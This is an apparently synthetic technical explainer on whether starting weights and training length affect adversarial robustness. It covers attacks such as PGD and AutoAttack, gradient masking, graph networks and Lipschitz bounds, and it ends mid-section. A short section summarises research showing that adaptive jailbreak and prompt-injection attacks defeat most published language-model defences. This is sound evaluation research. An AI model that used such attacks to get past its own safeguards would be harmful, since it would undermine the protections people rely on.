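# Whether Initialisation and Training Length Affect Adversarial Robustness

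## Adversarial inputs, starting weights and training length

A neural network is a function with many adjustable values, called weights. Training starts from an initial set of weights and changes them step by step until the network's outputs fit a collection of examples. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make the trained network get it wrong, and adversarial robustness is resistance to such inputs. Most research on robustness focuses on the data, the architecture or the training objective. Fewer studies examine whether the initial weights and the number of training steps affect the robustness of the finished network.

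Ennadir, Lutzeyer and colleagues (2025), in *If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization*, find that both starting weights and training length affect adversarial robustness. They worked mainly with networks that classify the nodes of a graph, and report gaps of up to 50% between ways of choosing the starting weights. Earlier research on starting weights focused mainly on whether a deep network trains at all and how fast.

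### Adversarial examples

Suppose a classifier multiplies each of 1,000 input coordinates by a weight of either +0.05 or −0.05, adds the products, and assigns the input to class A if the total is positive and to class B otherwise. For one input, the total is 1.0. An attacker who can change each coordinate by at most 0.03 lowers those with positive weights and raises those with negative weights, each by the full 0.03. Each change lowers the total by only 0.0015, but together the 1,000 changes lower it by 1.5, to −0.5, and the decision changes to class B. If the attacker had chosen the direction of each change at random, the total would typically have moved by about 0.05, and the decision would almost certainly have stayed the same.

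Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) showed in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that many small changes to an input can add up to a large change in a linear model's weighted sum. If the input has n coordinates, the weights have average magnitude m, and each coordinate can change by at most ε, the sum can change by up to εmn. This limit grows with n even when ε stays fixed. They tested a linear classifier that tells handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% on the original images to 99% after they shifted each pixel by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1.

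They also argued that deep networks are vulnerable for the same reason, because they behave too much like linear functions. This claim is disputed. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* tested the assumption directly in 2019 and found that an image and its adversarial counterpart lie on different linear pieces of the network, and that the network is markedly less linear along the attack direction than along a random one. The arithmetic above is exact for linear classifiers but provides only an intuition for deep networks.

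A statement about robustness needs a threat model, which specifies what the attacker knows, what they may change, and by how much. The limit on the size of the change is called the perturbation budget, usually written ε and measured in some norm. The l-infinity norm of a change is the largest alteration to any single coordinate. The l2 norm is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared alterations. In the example, the attack has an l-infinity norm of 0.03 and an l2 norm of about 0.95. An attacker could instead alter one coordinate by 0.95, which has the same l2 norm, but that would shift the total by less than 0.05. For graphs, Ennadir and colleagues use a budget that limits how many edges or features the attacker may edit.

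An attacker's knowledge of the network can matter as much as the attack budget. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The network correctly classified 46% of test images when the attacker had full access to it, and 64% when the attacker did not.

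Both figures are robust accuracies, meaning the share of test inputs that a network still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. Clean accuracy is the share it classifies correctly when the inputs are unaltered. Measured robust accuracy is only an upper limit on true robustness, since a better attack can only lower it. The gap between them can be wide under gradient masking, where the gradients an attack relies on carry no useful information.

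Some theoretical work, such as *Robustness in deep learning* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2022), studies "average robustness", which is roughly the expected change in the output when the perturbation is random. In the example, a random perturbation shifts the output by 0.05, while the worst-case perturbation shifts it by 1.5, so a result about the average case need not carry over to the worst case.

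### Starting weights

Gradient descent trains a network by repeatedly adjusting its weights θ to reduce a loss function, which measures how badly the network fits the training examples. Each update is θ ← θ − ηg, where the gradient g contains the slope of the loss with respect to each weight and the learning rate η scales the step. Initialisation is the choice of θ before the first update.

Setting every starting weight to zero fails. In a network of ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero, all-zero weights make every hidden unit output zero. The weights above those units then have a zero gradient, and so do the weights below, because the backward calculation multiplies by the zeros in between. Any other constant also fails, because hidden units with identical weights compute the same output, have the same gradient and so remain identical. In a demonstration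 with 16 hidden units, *Numerical Stability and Initialization*, from the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, found that the largest difference between the units' gradients was 0.00 under a constant start and 0.09 to 0.21 under random starts. Zero weights minimise the mathematical bound on vulnerability that Ennadir and colleagues derive, but those researchers concede that a network starting from zero learns poorly.

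The starting weights are random with mean zero, which leaves their scale to be chosen. When a unit sums n_in weighted inputs, the mean square of the sum is n_in × τ² times that of the inputs, where τ² is the variance of the weights. A ReLU then halves it, so each layer multiplies the signal's mean square by n_in × τ²/2, and small departures from one compound across layers. In layers of 256 units with a standard deviation of 0.01, this factor is 0.0128, and nine layers multiply the mean square by about 10⁻¹⁷. With a standard deviation of 1, nine layers multiply it by about 10¹⁹. The common schemes choose a variance that keeps the factor near one. In the table, n_out is the number of units in the layer.

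| Scheme | Variance of each weight | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun | 1 / n_in | Keeps the forward signal steady through a linear layer |
| Xavier (Glorot) | 2 / (n_in + n_out) | Compromise between a steady forward signal and a steady backward gradient |
| He (Kaiming) | 2 / n_in | Doubles the LeCun variance to make up for the half that ReLU removes |

The second row comes from Glorot and Bengio (2010), in *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks*, and the third from He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*. The names are less reliable than the formulas. Xavier and LeCun initialisation are the same when a layer has equal numbers of inputs and outputs, and He and colleagues use "Xavier" for a variance of 1/n_in. Software libraries often default to 1/(3n_in) or another value, so a paper that reports only "default initialisation"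 does not specify the scale.

Orthogonal initialisation controls more than the variance, because it draws a whole weight matrix at random from the orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect vectors without changing their length. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning in deep linear neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) introduced this method and showed that it makes learning time independent of depth in networks without non-linear units. *Provable Benefit of Orthogonal Initialization in Optimizing Deep Linear Networks* (2020) later proved that these networks converge faster from orthogonal starting weights than from Gaussian ones.

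The initialisation scheme can determine whether a network trains at all, but it may have almost no effect on clean accuracy once training succeeds. Dive into Deep Learning trained a ten-layer network on small images of clothing for ten epochs. With starting weights drawn at a standard deviation of 0.01, accuracy never rose above the chance level of 10%, while Xavier initialisation reached 81–85% and He initialisation 85–87%. In the experiments of He and colleagues, a 30-layer network learned with their scheme but stalled completely with Xavier. On a 14-layer network that both schemes could train, the error rates on the ImageNet photograph collection were 33.82% and 33.90%, and He and colleagues found neither scheme clearly better. These results don't show whether robust accuracy is equally unaffected, because clean accuracy measures performance only on natural inputs, not on slightly altered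 versions of them.

Papers on this topic use "initialisation" for several things that should be kept separate. One is the random seed, which selects one draw of starting weights from a fixed scheme. Runs that use different seeds differ only by chance, but often in more than their starting weights. When Goodfellow and colleagues repeated a training run with five seeds, each seed also determined the order of the training examples and which units were randomly switched off during training. Four runs ended at 0.77% error on clean test images and one at 0.83%. The scheme itself, including its scale, is a design decision that shifts the whole distribution of possible starting weights, and measuring its effect requires averaging over seeds.

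Pretrained weights differ from random starting weights because they come from an earlier training run and contain information about data. Glorot and Bengio call pretraining "a particular form of initialization", which is formally correct, and note that its benefit in deep networks of the time did not vanish as the number of training examples grew. This is good evidence that starting weights can have lasting effects, but it is little evidence about whether those effects differ between random draws.

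### Training length

In practice each update uses a small batch of examples, and an epoch is one pass over the whole training set. With 50,000 training images and batches of ten, as in some of Glorot and Bengio's experiments, an epoch is 5,000 updates. An epoch count is therefore hard to interpret without the batch size and the learning rate.

Training length is likely to affect which patterns a network learns, as well as how well it learns them. Saxe and colleagues solved the training of a small linear network exactly and found that the time needed to learn a pattern is inversely proportional to its strength in the data. A correlation one tenth as strong takes roughly ten times as long to learn, so stopping early leaves out the weak patterns. The size of small random starting weights affects the timing only logarithmically. The calculation does not show whether learning the weak patterns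 makes a network more or less robust to adversarial inputs.

The effect of adding epochs depends on several other settings, such as the learning-rate schedule, which lowers η during training in sudden drops or along a smooth curve. Researchers would report "more epochs" whether they added 100 epochs at the final, tiny rate, which barely moves the weights, or stretched the whole schedule, which gives the network far more training at high rates.

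Weight decay also reduces the direct contribution of the starting weights. It shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each update, θ ← (1 − ηλ)θ − ηg, where λ sets the strength. If η is 0.1 and λ is 0.0005, the direct contribution of the starting weights falls to about 37% of its original size after 20,000 updates and below 1% after 100,000. The starting weights can still have an indirect effect, because the early gradients depended on them.

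Early stopping keeps the weights from the epoch that did best on a validation set, which contains examples held out of training. The best epoch can depend on the measure used. Goodfellow and colleagues noticed that one network's validation error had levelled off while its error on adversarial versions of the same images was still changing, and they chose the stopping point by the adversarial error. A network tuned for clean accuracy may therefore have stopped training too early or too late for robustness.

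### Training against an attacker

Everything so far describes ordinary training, on unaltered inputs. Adversarial training puts the attacker inside the loop. Mądry and colleagues write it as a min-max problem:

**min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]**

Here x is an input with correct label y, δ is the perturbation, S is the set of perturbations the threat model allows, L is the loss, and E is the average over the data. The inner maximisation is the attack, which finds the allowed perturbation that gives the highest loss for the current weights. The outer minimisation is the training, which adjusts the weights to make that loss small.

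For the linear classifier at the start of the section, the inner problem has an exact answer. The worst l-infinity perturbation moves the total by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, here 0.03 × 50 = 1.5. Halving every weight reduces the attack's effect to 0.75, but it also reduces the total from 1.0 to 0.5, so the decision still flips. Robustness depends on the attack's effect relative to the margin, so small weights, including those obtained from small starting weights, are not enough to make the classifier robust.

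Deep networks have no such formula, so adversarial training approximates the inner maximum with an attack. Goodfellow and colleagues used a single step along the sign of the gradient and trained on an equal mixture of clean and altered images. For one type of network, error on such one-step examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, though the adversarially trained network was also larger. Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps and moves the result back into S after each one.

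PGD also needs a starting point, and researchers call that choice "initialisation" too. Mądry and colleagues started the attack from random points within the allowed set and, for a handful of images, repeated it from 100,000 such points. The final losses clustered tightly. Because the weights stayed fixed, the experiment tested only the starting value of δ, which the attacker picks afresh for every attack. It has no bearing on the starting value of θ, which the trainer picks once. A paper about "better initialisation for adversarial training" could be about either.

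### What the evidence has to settle

The claim that initialisation and training length affect robustness combines several claims, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others. One is that two networks trained in the same way, to similar clean accuracy, differ in robust accuracy because they started from different weights. The answer could depend on whether those weights differ because of the random seed, the initialisation scheme or pretraining.

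Further training could also improve or reduce adversarial robustness. Ordinary and adversarial training need separate treatment, if only because adversarial training is prone to robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy falls on test data while still rising on training data.

All of this assumes that the measured differences in robustness are real. If a network looks more robust because its starting weights leave an attack with useless gradients, the initialisation may have affected only the measurement. A gap between two initialisation schemes is interesting when it is larger than the spread between seeds and persists under a stronger attack.

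## How robustness is measured, and how weak attacks overstate it

Researchers cannot test every possible perturbation of an image. Even if an attacker could only raise or lower each of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 photograph by the full budget, there would be 2³⁰⁷² perturbations to test. Researchers instead run an attack that searches for a harmful perturbation, and count the inputs on which the search fails. Measured robust accuracy therefore depends on the attack as well as the network.

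### Projected gradient descent

PGD keeps the network's weights fixed and changes the input x to raise the loss. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, describe an update that amounts to

**x ← Proj(x + αg)**

where g is a direction, α is the step size and Proj moves the result back into the budget. The full procedure is:

1. Choose a loss. The usual choice is cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability that the network assigns to the correct class.
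2. Pick a random starting point within the budget around the original input.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input and convert it into a direction g. Under an l-infinity budget, g is the sign of each coordinate of the gradient. Under an l2 budget, it is the gradient divided by its length.
4. Add αg to the current input.
5. Project. Under an l-infinity budget, this means clipping any coordinate that has moved by more than ε. Under an l2 budget, it means shrinking the whole perturbation to length ε if it is longer than that.
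6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 a set number of times, then restart from a new random point.

An input counts towards robust accuracy only if the network classifies it correctly in every run of the attack. A common limit on the perturbation for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or about 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a colour value of 0.500 can move between 0.469 and 0.531. An attack with a step size of 2/255 takes four steps to move from the original value to the edge of that range.

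Steps that are too few or too small weaken the attack. Tramèr and colleagues examined a defence that trains several networks together and rewards them for making diverse predictions. Its original evaluation used ten steps of ε/10, which together can move a coordinate by at most ε. The allowed range is 2ε wide, so an attack that starts at one end cannot get past the middle. Robust accuracy in that evaluation was 30.4% at ε = 0.02. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, measured 0.18% with 100 steps of an improved version of PGD.

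PGD with a fixed step size can remain a weak attack even when it runs for many steps. Croce and Hein ran PGD for 1,000 steps at seven step sizes and found that the loss usually levelled off after a few steps, below what a better search could reach. Their improved version, Auto-PGD, requires the user to choose only the number of steps. It starts with a step size of 2ε and checks its progress at intervals. If fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step size and continues from the best point so far.

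Restarts help because the loss can have many local peaks, and different starting points lead to different ones. According to Tramèr and colleagues, several attempts per input can raise an attack's success rate by 10% or more. Restarts do not always help much, though. Mądry and colleagues obtained similar final losses from 100,000 starting points, both for ordinarily trained and for adversarially trained networks.

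### Upper and lower limits

Measured robust accuracy is only an upper limit on the true value, because when an attack fails on an input, a better search might still find an adversarial example. When an attack succeeds, anyone can confirm the example by checking that the altered input is within the budget and that the network gets it wrong.

A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within the budget can change the network's decision on a given input. It comes from calculating an upper limit on how much any such perturbation could change the output. If that limit is too small to change the decision, the input is safe from every attack within the budget, including attacks that nobody has invented. If it is larger, the input may still be safe, because the calculation can overestimate the effect of a perturbation. The share of inputs with a certificate is therefore a lower limit on robust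 accuracy.

The two limits are equal for a linear classifier. In the earlier example, the total was 1.0 and the absolute weights summed to 50, so no l-infinity perturbation smaller than 0.02 can change the decision, but one just above 0.02 can. In a deep network, errors compound across layers, so a method that overestimates each layer's effect by 20% overestimates the combined effect of ten layers by a factor of about six.

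The limits can still be close when researchers train a network to be certifiable. Croce and Hein tested one such network on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Its certified accuracy was 93.32%, and their attacks reduced its measured robust accuracy to 93.96%, so the true value is known to within 0.64 percentage points. The developers' own attacks had given 96.38%. Most networks have no useful certificate, so only the upper limit is known.

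Upper limits on robust accuracy are not enough to rank two networks. If network A scores 50% under an attack and network B scores 40%, A's true robust accuracy could still be 30% and B's 40%. Croce and Hein's stronger attacks reversed the ranking of two CIFAR-10 networks in this way. A network trained by adversarial interpolation fell from a published robust accuracy of 68.7% to 36.45%, while one trained with extra unlabelled images fell only from 62.5% to 59.53%. A comparison of two initialisation schemes could go wrong in the same way if the attack works less well on one of them.

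### Large logits can hide adversarial examples

Gradient masking has several causes, but the size of the network's output scores matters most for claims about initialisation and training length. A classifier's last layer computes one score per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. With two classes, the probabilities depend only on the margin m, which is the logit of the correct class minus the logit of the other class. The cross-entropy loss is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), and its gradient with respect to the input is

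**∇L = −∇m / (1 + eᵐ)**

∇m determines the direction of this gradient, and the factor 1/(1 + eᵐ) only shortens it. The factor is about 0.0067 at a margin of 5 and about 2 in a billion at a margin of 20.

Multiplying all the network's logits by 4 keeps the order of the classes the same for every input, so the decision boundary does not move and the network is exactly as robust as before. But an input that had a margin of 5 now has a margin of 20, and the gradient of the loss at that input is about 800,000 times smaller, even though ∇m has quadrupled.

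A network's logits may be much larger at epoch 500 than at epoch 50, even where its decisions are the same, because cross-entropy never reaches zero at a finite margin. Once the network classifies every training example correctly, gradient descent can still reduce the loss by enlarging the margins, and one way to do this is to scale up the logits. Weight decay works against this growth.

A larger weight scale has the same effect. In a ReLU network without bias terms (constants added to each unit's sum), multiplying one layer's weights by a positive number multiplies the logits by that number. If the weights in each of ten layers are 15% larger, the logits are about four times as large, and a margin of 5 becomes about 20. This holds exactly for the finished network's weights, but a larger scale at the start of training matters only to the extent that it survives training.

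Whether large logits weaken an attack depends on how the attack uses the gradient. If each step is proportional to the gradient, an attack with a gradient 800,000 times smaller barely changes the input. PGD under an l-infinity budget uses only the signs of the gradient's components, and the l2 steps described above divide the gradient by its length. With two classes and exact arithmetic, changing the scale of the logits therefore affects neither kind of step. With more than two classes, the scale also changes how much each wrong class contributes to the gradient, so the gradient's direction can shift a little.

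Rounding removes this immunity. The cross-entropy gradient contains the term (p − 1) times the gradient of the correct class's logit, where p is the probability of the correct class. In single precision, the usual 32-bit format, p rounds to exactly 1 above a margin of about 17, and this term becomes zero. The attack then follows only the gradient of the other class's logit. At a margin of roughly 90 to 100, the other class's probability also rounds to zero. Every coordinate of the gradient is then zero, and so is its sign, so PGD stays where it started. In half precision, a 16-bit format, the whole gradient becomes zero at a margin of about 17.

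Croce and Hein demonstrated this on a published CIFAR-10 defence. Almost every coordinate of the gradient was zero, so PGD was ineffective. They divided the logits by 10, 100 and 1,000, which leaves every decision unchanged, and the same attack then gave a much more accurate estimate. With the original logits, even Auto-PGD on cross-entropy gave a robust accuracy of 79.67%, barely below the clean accuracy of 81.30%. Their other attacks reduced it to about 40%.

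Rescaling the logits sometimes removes only a small part of the false robustness. Tramèr and colleagues examined a defence that replaces the usual training loss with one that pulls each class towards its own target point. The largest logit tended to be near 0 and the others near −200, and single precision cannot represent e⁻²⁰⁰, which is about 10⁻⁸⁷. Dividing the logits by a large constant lowered the measured robust accuracy only from 24% to 18%. When they instead aimed the attack directly at the target points of the other classes, the accuracy fell below 0.5%.

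A different loss can avoid the shrinking factor. The margin loss of Carlini and Wagner is the largest wrong logit minus the correct one, and it contains no exponentials, so its gradient does not fade as the network becomes more confident. It still grows and shrinks with the logits, however, so an extreme scale could cause numerical trouble. Croce and Hein removed this dependence with the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

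**DLR = −(correct logit − largest wrong logit) / (largest logit − third-largest logit)**

For logits of 20, 5 and −10, with the first class correct, DLR is −15/30 = −0.5. Multiplying all three logits by four gives −60/120, which is also −0.5. The formula works only with three or more classes.

The choice of loss can matter more than the search method. Croce and Hein compared losses and search methods on 43 networks trained to resist l-infinity attacks. Under the most effective fixed-step version of PGD, average robust accuracy was 54.84% with cross-entropy and 50.47% with DLR. Under Auto-PGD, it was 54.00% and 48.53%. Switching from cross-entropy to DLR lowered the average by four to five percentage points, while switching from PGD to Auto-PGD lowered it by one to two.

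### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein combined four attacks into AutoAttack, which runs with fixed settings so that the result does not depend on how well a researcher tunes it. An input counts as robust only if all four attacks fail.

- **Auto-PGD on cross-entropy** runs once for 100 steps. It is cheap, and it is useful against networks with random components because it keeps lowering the probability of the correct class after the decision has changed.
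- **Auto-PGD on a targeted DLR loss** steers the input towards each of nine wrong classes in turn. The scale of the logits does not affect it.
- **FAB** looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the decision, instead of the highest loss within a fixed budget. It uses the gradients of the logits themselves, and it can work on some networks where masking defeats PGD.
- **Square Attack** tries random changes and keeps those that help, using up to 5,000 queries. It needs the network's output scores but no gradients, so uninformative gradients cannot mislead it.

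Each of these attacks fails badly on at least one network. The table shows Croce and Hein's measurements for five CIFAR-10 defences, alongside the robust accuracy their developers originally published. All figures are percentages. The budget is about 0.031 in every row except the last, where it is 0.02.

| Defence | Published | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | FAB | Square | AutoAttack |
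|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 47.04 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 |
| Control of level sets (the rescaling example) | 43.17 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 |
| Target point for each class | 31.4 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 52.4 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |
| Diverse ensemble | 30.4 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 88.55 | 0.00 |

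The cross-entropy attack is nearly useless against the second and third defences, as expected when logits are very large. Square Attack is the strongest of the four attacks against k-Winners-Take-All, which keeps only the largest values in each layer and so makes the output jump as the input changes. On the diverse ensemble, the gradient attacks find nearly all the adversarial examples and Square Attack finds almost none. Accuracy under the combined attacks can be lower than under any single attack, because different attacks can succeed on different images.

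AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the published figure for all but one of 49 networks without random components, and the exception differed by 0.03 percentage points. The drop exceeded 10 points for 13 networks and 30 points for eight of those. It was only three points for the network of Mądry and colleagues. Most of the robustness produced by adversarial training against a strong attack remained under AutoAttack, which was not true of many more elaborate defences.

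RobustBench, a public leaderboard started in 2020, ranks image classifiers using AutoAttack. Using a standard attack makes results easier to compare, but it can miss adversarial examples. For a network defended by k-Winners-Take-All, robust accuracy was 18.50% under AutoAttack. Croce and Hein measured 8.0% on 500 images when they ran Square Attack with 10,000 queries and ten restarts. Tramèr and colleagues designed an attack for this defence that averages gradients over 20,000 random points near the input, and it reduced the robust accuracy of another network with the same defence to 0.16%. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test.

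### Re-examinations of image defences

The attack on k-Winners-Take-All was adaptive. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) define an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is completely specified, by an attacker who has full knowledge of it and is limited only by the threat model. They applied this standard to nine defences that the machine-learning conference ICLR accepted in 2018. All nine papers claimed robustness against an attacker with full access, but offered no certificate.

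Seven of the nine relied on what Athalye and colleagues call obfuscated gradients, a form of gradient masking that follows from a defence's design. They broke six completely and one partially. They found three ways in which the gradients had become useless:

- Some defences had steps with no usable gradient. One replaced each colour value with a string of zeros and ones, and reported a robust accuracy of 50%. Athalye and colleagues substituted a smooth approximation when computing the gradient and reduced this to 0%.
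- Others added randomness, so the gradient from one run was a poor guide to the next. A defence that randomly resized and padded images fell from 32.8% to 0% when the attack averaged gradients over many random draws.
- A defence called PixelDefend passed the input repeatedly through a second network before classification, which made gradients vanish. Its robust accuracy fell from 46% to 9%.

The two defences that held up were adversarial training as Mądry and colleagues practise it, with 47% accuracy under attack, and a variant of it, with 15% under a smaller attack budget. Adversarial training with a weak attack could even reduce robustness. The defence that used strings of zeros and ones had reported 80% accuracy when its developers added adversarial training, but the attack they trained against was too weak. Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 30%, well below the 47% that adversarial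 training achieved alone.

Several signs can reveal gradient masking without a custom attack. Athalye and colleagues list five:

- An attack that takes one step does better than one that takes many.
- An attack without access to the gradients does better than one with access.
- An unlimited budget does not bring the attack's success rate to 100%.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that a gradient attack misses.
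- A larger budget does not make the attack more successful.

The table above shows the second sign for the level-set defence, where Square Attack, which uses no gradients, gives 47.99% and the gradient-based cross-entropy attack gives 79.67%. The absence of these signs is weaker evidence against masking than their presence is for it. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, object that researchers had begun to treat the list of signs as a sufficient test, although it does not cover every case of masking. Athalye and colleagues gave the same warning when they published the list.

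By 2020, nearly all new defence papers included some form of adaptive attack. To find out whether this had stopped evaluations from overstating robustness, Tramèr and colleagues selected 13 defences from leading conferences, each to illustrate a different idea. They circumvented all 13. The sample was not random, so it cannot show what share of all defences would fail, but it shows that an evaluation described as adaptive can still be too weak. A common mistake was to reuse an attack that had broken an earlier defence without changing it to fit the new one.

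One of the 13 gives each class a binary code and trains a separate classifier for each digit of the code. Its developers reported a robust accuracy of 57% at ε = 0.031 and nearly 40% at ε = 0.5. The second figure cannot be right, because a budget of 0.5 lets an attacker turn every image the same flat grey, after which no classifier can beat chance. The reported accuracy was too high because a series of logarithms and other functions made the gradients numerically unstable. Tramèr and colleagues removed these functions from the gradient calculation and used a margin loss, which brought the accuracy at ε = 0.031 below 20%. It fell below 5% when they also targeted each of the nine wrong classes, with five restarts for each, and counted a success at any step instead of only the last.

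Studies of initialisation usually compare networks with no added defence, so most of these failures do not apply to them directly. The exceptions are numerical problems, poorly tuned attacks, and the practice of making adversarial examples on one network and testing them on another. Tramèr and colleagues warn that such transferred attacks are often weak, because networks with the same architecture can differ greatly inside if they started from different weights. If a researcher makes adversarial examples on a network with the default initialisation and tests them on networks with other initialisations, the default may look least robust only because the attack was made for it.

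### Graph networks

Ennadir and colleagues reported the largest effects of initialisation, mainly in graph networks, where weak evaluations have been common. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 49 published defences for such networks and found that almost none of the papers had tested them against adaptive attacks. The usual method was to compute harmful changes for an ordinary graph network and reuse them against the defended one.

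Before running any experiments, the researchers chose seven defences that covered the main approaches. They then designed attacks for each one. The attacker knew everything about the network and could add or delete edges, either before or after training. The experiments used two standard citation graphs and five random splits of the data. To avoid depending on a single attack budget, the researchers measured the area under the curve of accuracy against budget. Adaptive attacks reduced this area by 40% on average compared with copied attacks. This is a relative reduction in the area, not a fall of 40 percentage points in accuracy.

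Almost half of the defences did worse than an ordinary, undefended graph network. One that simplifies the graph before classification fell below 24% accuracy when the attacker changed 2% of the edges. A few defences kept some advantage in some settings, but less than their developers had reported. These results show that a published gap in robustness between graph networks can depend heavily on the attack used to measure it. They concern added defences, so they do not show that the reported effects of initialisation are false.

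Cross-entropy causes an additional problem on graphs, because an attack on a whole graph has one budget for all nodes, whereas an attack on a set of images has a separate budget for each image. Suppose that one edge change would move the margin of an already misclassified node from −5 to −6, and another would move the margin of a correctly classified node from +1 to −0.1. An attack that maximises cross-entropy would use its budget on the first change, which raises the total loss by about 1.0, rather than the second, which raises it by only about 0.43 but causes a new error. Mujkanovic and colleagues therefore used losses that give little or no reward for making an existing error worse.

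The random seed can affect a graph attack too. Against one defence, changes that the attacker made before training worked only if the network then trained with the same seed used to design them. Mujkanovic and colleagues solved this by designing the changes against several networks with different seeds. Otherwise, they would have mistaken the attack's poor transfer between training runs for robustness.

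### Language models

Research on language models has repeated many of these mistakes. The attacks are usually jailbreaks, which get a model to produce harmful content it should refuse, or prompt injections, which hide instructions in material the model reads. Researchers report the attack success rate, and a low rate makes a defence appear to work. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) criticises academic evaluations for relying on attacks that do not adapt to the defence, although a well-resourced attacker would adapt.

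In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 recent defences of several kinds against attackers who adapted to each defence and had ample computing resources. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. The original tests, which used fixed collections of known attacks or searches with little computing power, had found success rates near zero for most of the defences.

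These defences were added to existing models, and Nasr and colleagues did not vary the starting weights or the length of training. Their results still show that a fixed collection of attacks gives limited evidence about the effect of either. A language model that resists more of the collection after further training may have become more robust in general, or only better at recognising those attacks.

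## Theory: bounds that depend on the initial weights and the number of epochs

Ennadir and colleagues support their claim with theorems as well as experiments. The theorems give an upper bound on how far an attacker can move a network's output, and this bound rises with the size of the starting weights and the number of epochs. To derive it, they first bound the output change by the size of the trained weight matrices, which is a standard step. They then bound the size of those matrices using the starting weights and the length of training, and most of the difficulties are in this second step.

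### From layer norms to output changes

The theorems concern adversarial risk, which is the average over inputs of the largest change in the output that a perturbation within the budget ε can cause. Ennadir and colleagues call a network (ε, γ)-robust if this risk is at most γ, so a smaller γ is a stronger guarantee.

The spectral norm of a weight matrix, written ‖W‖, is the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen a vector. If an attacker changes the input by a vector of length ε, the change has length at most ε‖W₁‖ after the first weight matrix. Common activation functions such as ReLU and tanh never increase the distance between two inputs, so the change is no longer after the activation. Repeating the argument for all K layers gives

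**‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ ε × ‖W₁‖ × ‖W₂‖ × … × ‖W_K‖**

The network's Lipschitz constant is the smallest number that could replace the product of norms with the inequality still holding for every pair of inputs. *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2018) includes the same inequality for ReLU networks, and many methods for certifying or training robust networks build on this inequality.

The product of the layers' norms can be far too large, because the direction one layer stretches most may not be the direction the next layer stretches most. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the opposite. Each has a norm of 2, so the product is 4, but together they leave every vector unchanged.

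The exact Lipschitz constant is impractical to compute for large networks, so *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (Khromov and Singh, 2023) compared an upper and a lower limit on it. The upper limit was the product of norms, and the lower limit was the network's steepest slope at any training example. For a small classifier with two-dimensional inputs, the lower limit was 136 and the upper limit was 389. A search over a million points gave about 144, close to the lower limit. For ResNet50, a standard image classifier with 50 layers, the two limits differed by about 40 orders of magnitude, and the upper limit was already around 10²⁷ before training.

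### From starting weights to trained weights

To bring in the starting weights, Ennadir and colleagues follow one layer through gradient descent. Its weights start at W₀ and converge to W*, a local minimum of the loss. They assume that the loss is L-smooth, meaning that its gradient changes by at most L times the distance the weights move. They also assume that the learning rate η is at most 1/L. The argument has three steps:

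1. The gradient is zero at W*, so at step t its size is at most L‖W_t − W*‖.
2. An update therefore adds at most ηL‖W_t − W*‖ to the norm of the weights. The distance ‖W_t − W*‖ is itself at most ‖W_t‖ + ‖W*‖, so ‖W_{t+1}‖ ≤ (1 + ηL)‖W_t‖ + ηL‖W*‖.
3. Applying this inequality t times gives

**‖W_t‖ ≤ (1 + ηL)ᵗ ‖W₀‖ + [(1 + ηL)ᵗ − 1] ‖W*‖**

The published theorem is simpler and looser. Since ηL is at most 1, it replaces 1 + ηL with 2 and rounds up the second term. Putting the result into the product of norms gives Theorem 6, which covers ordinary deep networks:

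**γ = ε × the product over all layers of (2ᵗ ‖W₀‖ + 2ᵗ⁺¹ ‖W*‖)**

Suppose a network has two layers, each with a starting norm of 1 and a final norm of 2, and ηL is 0.01. After 300 epochs, 1.01³⁰⁰ is about 19.8, so the sharper limit is 19.8 × 1 + 18.8 × 2, or about 57, for each layer's norm and about 3,300 for their product. The actual product once the network has converged is 2 × 2 = 4. The published formula gives limits of about 10⁹¹ per layer and 10¹⁸² for the product.

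Ennadir and colleagues note that (1 + ηL)ᵗ can replace 2ᵗ, and that for a small learning rate this is roughly 1 + ηLt, which grows linearly with training length. But the approximation requires ηLt to be small, which a small η alone does not guarantee. In the example, ηLt is 3, so the linear formula gives 4 instead of 19.8.

The theorem also assumes one update per epoch, which is correct only when each update uses the whole training set. With 5,000 updates per epoch, t is 5,000 after one epoch, and 1.01⁵⁰⁰⁰ is about 4 × 10²¹.

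### Why the limit grows with training

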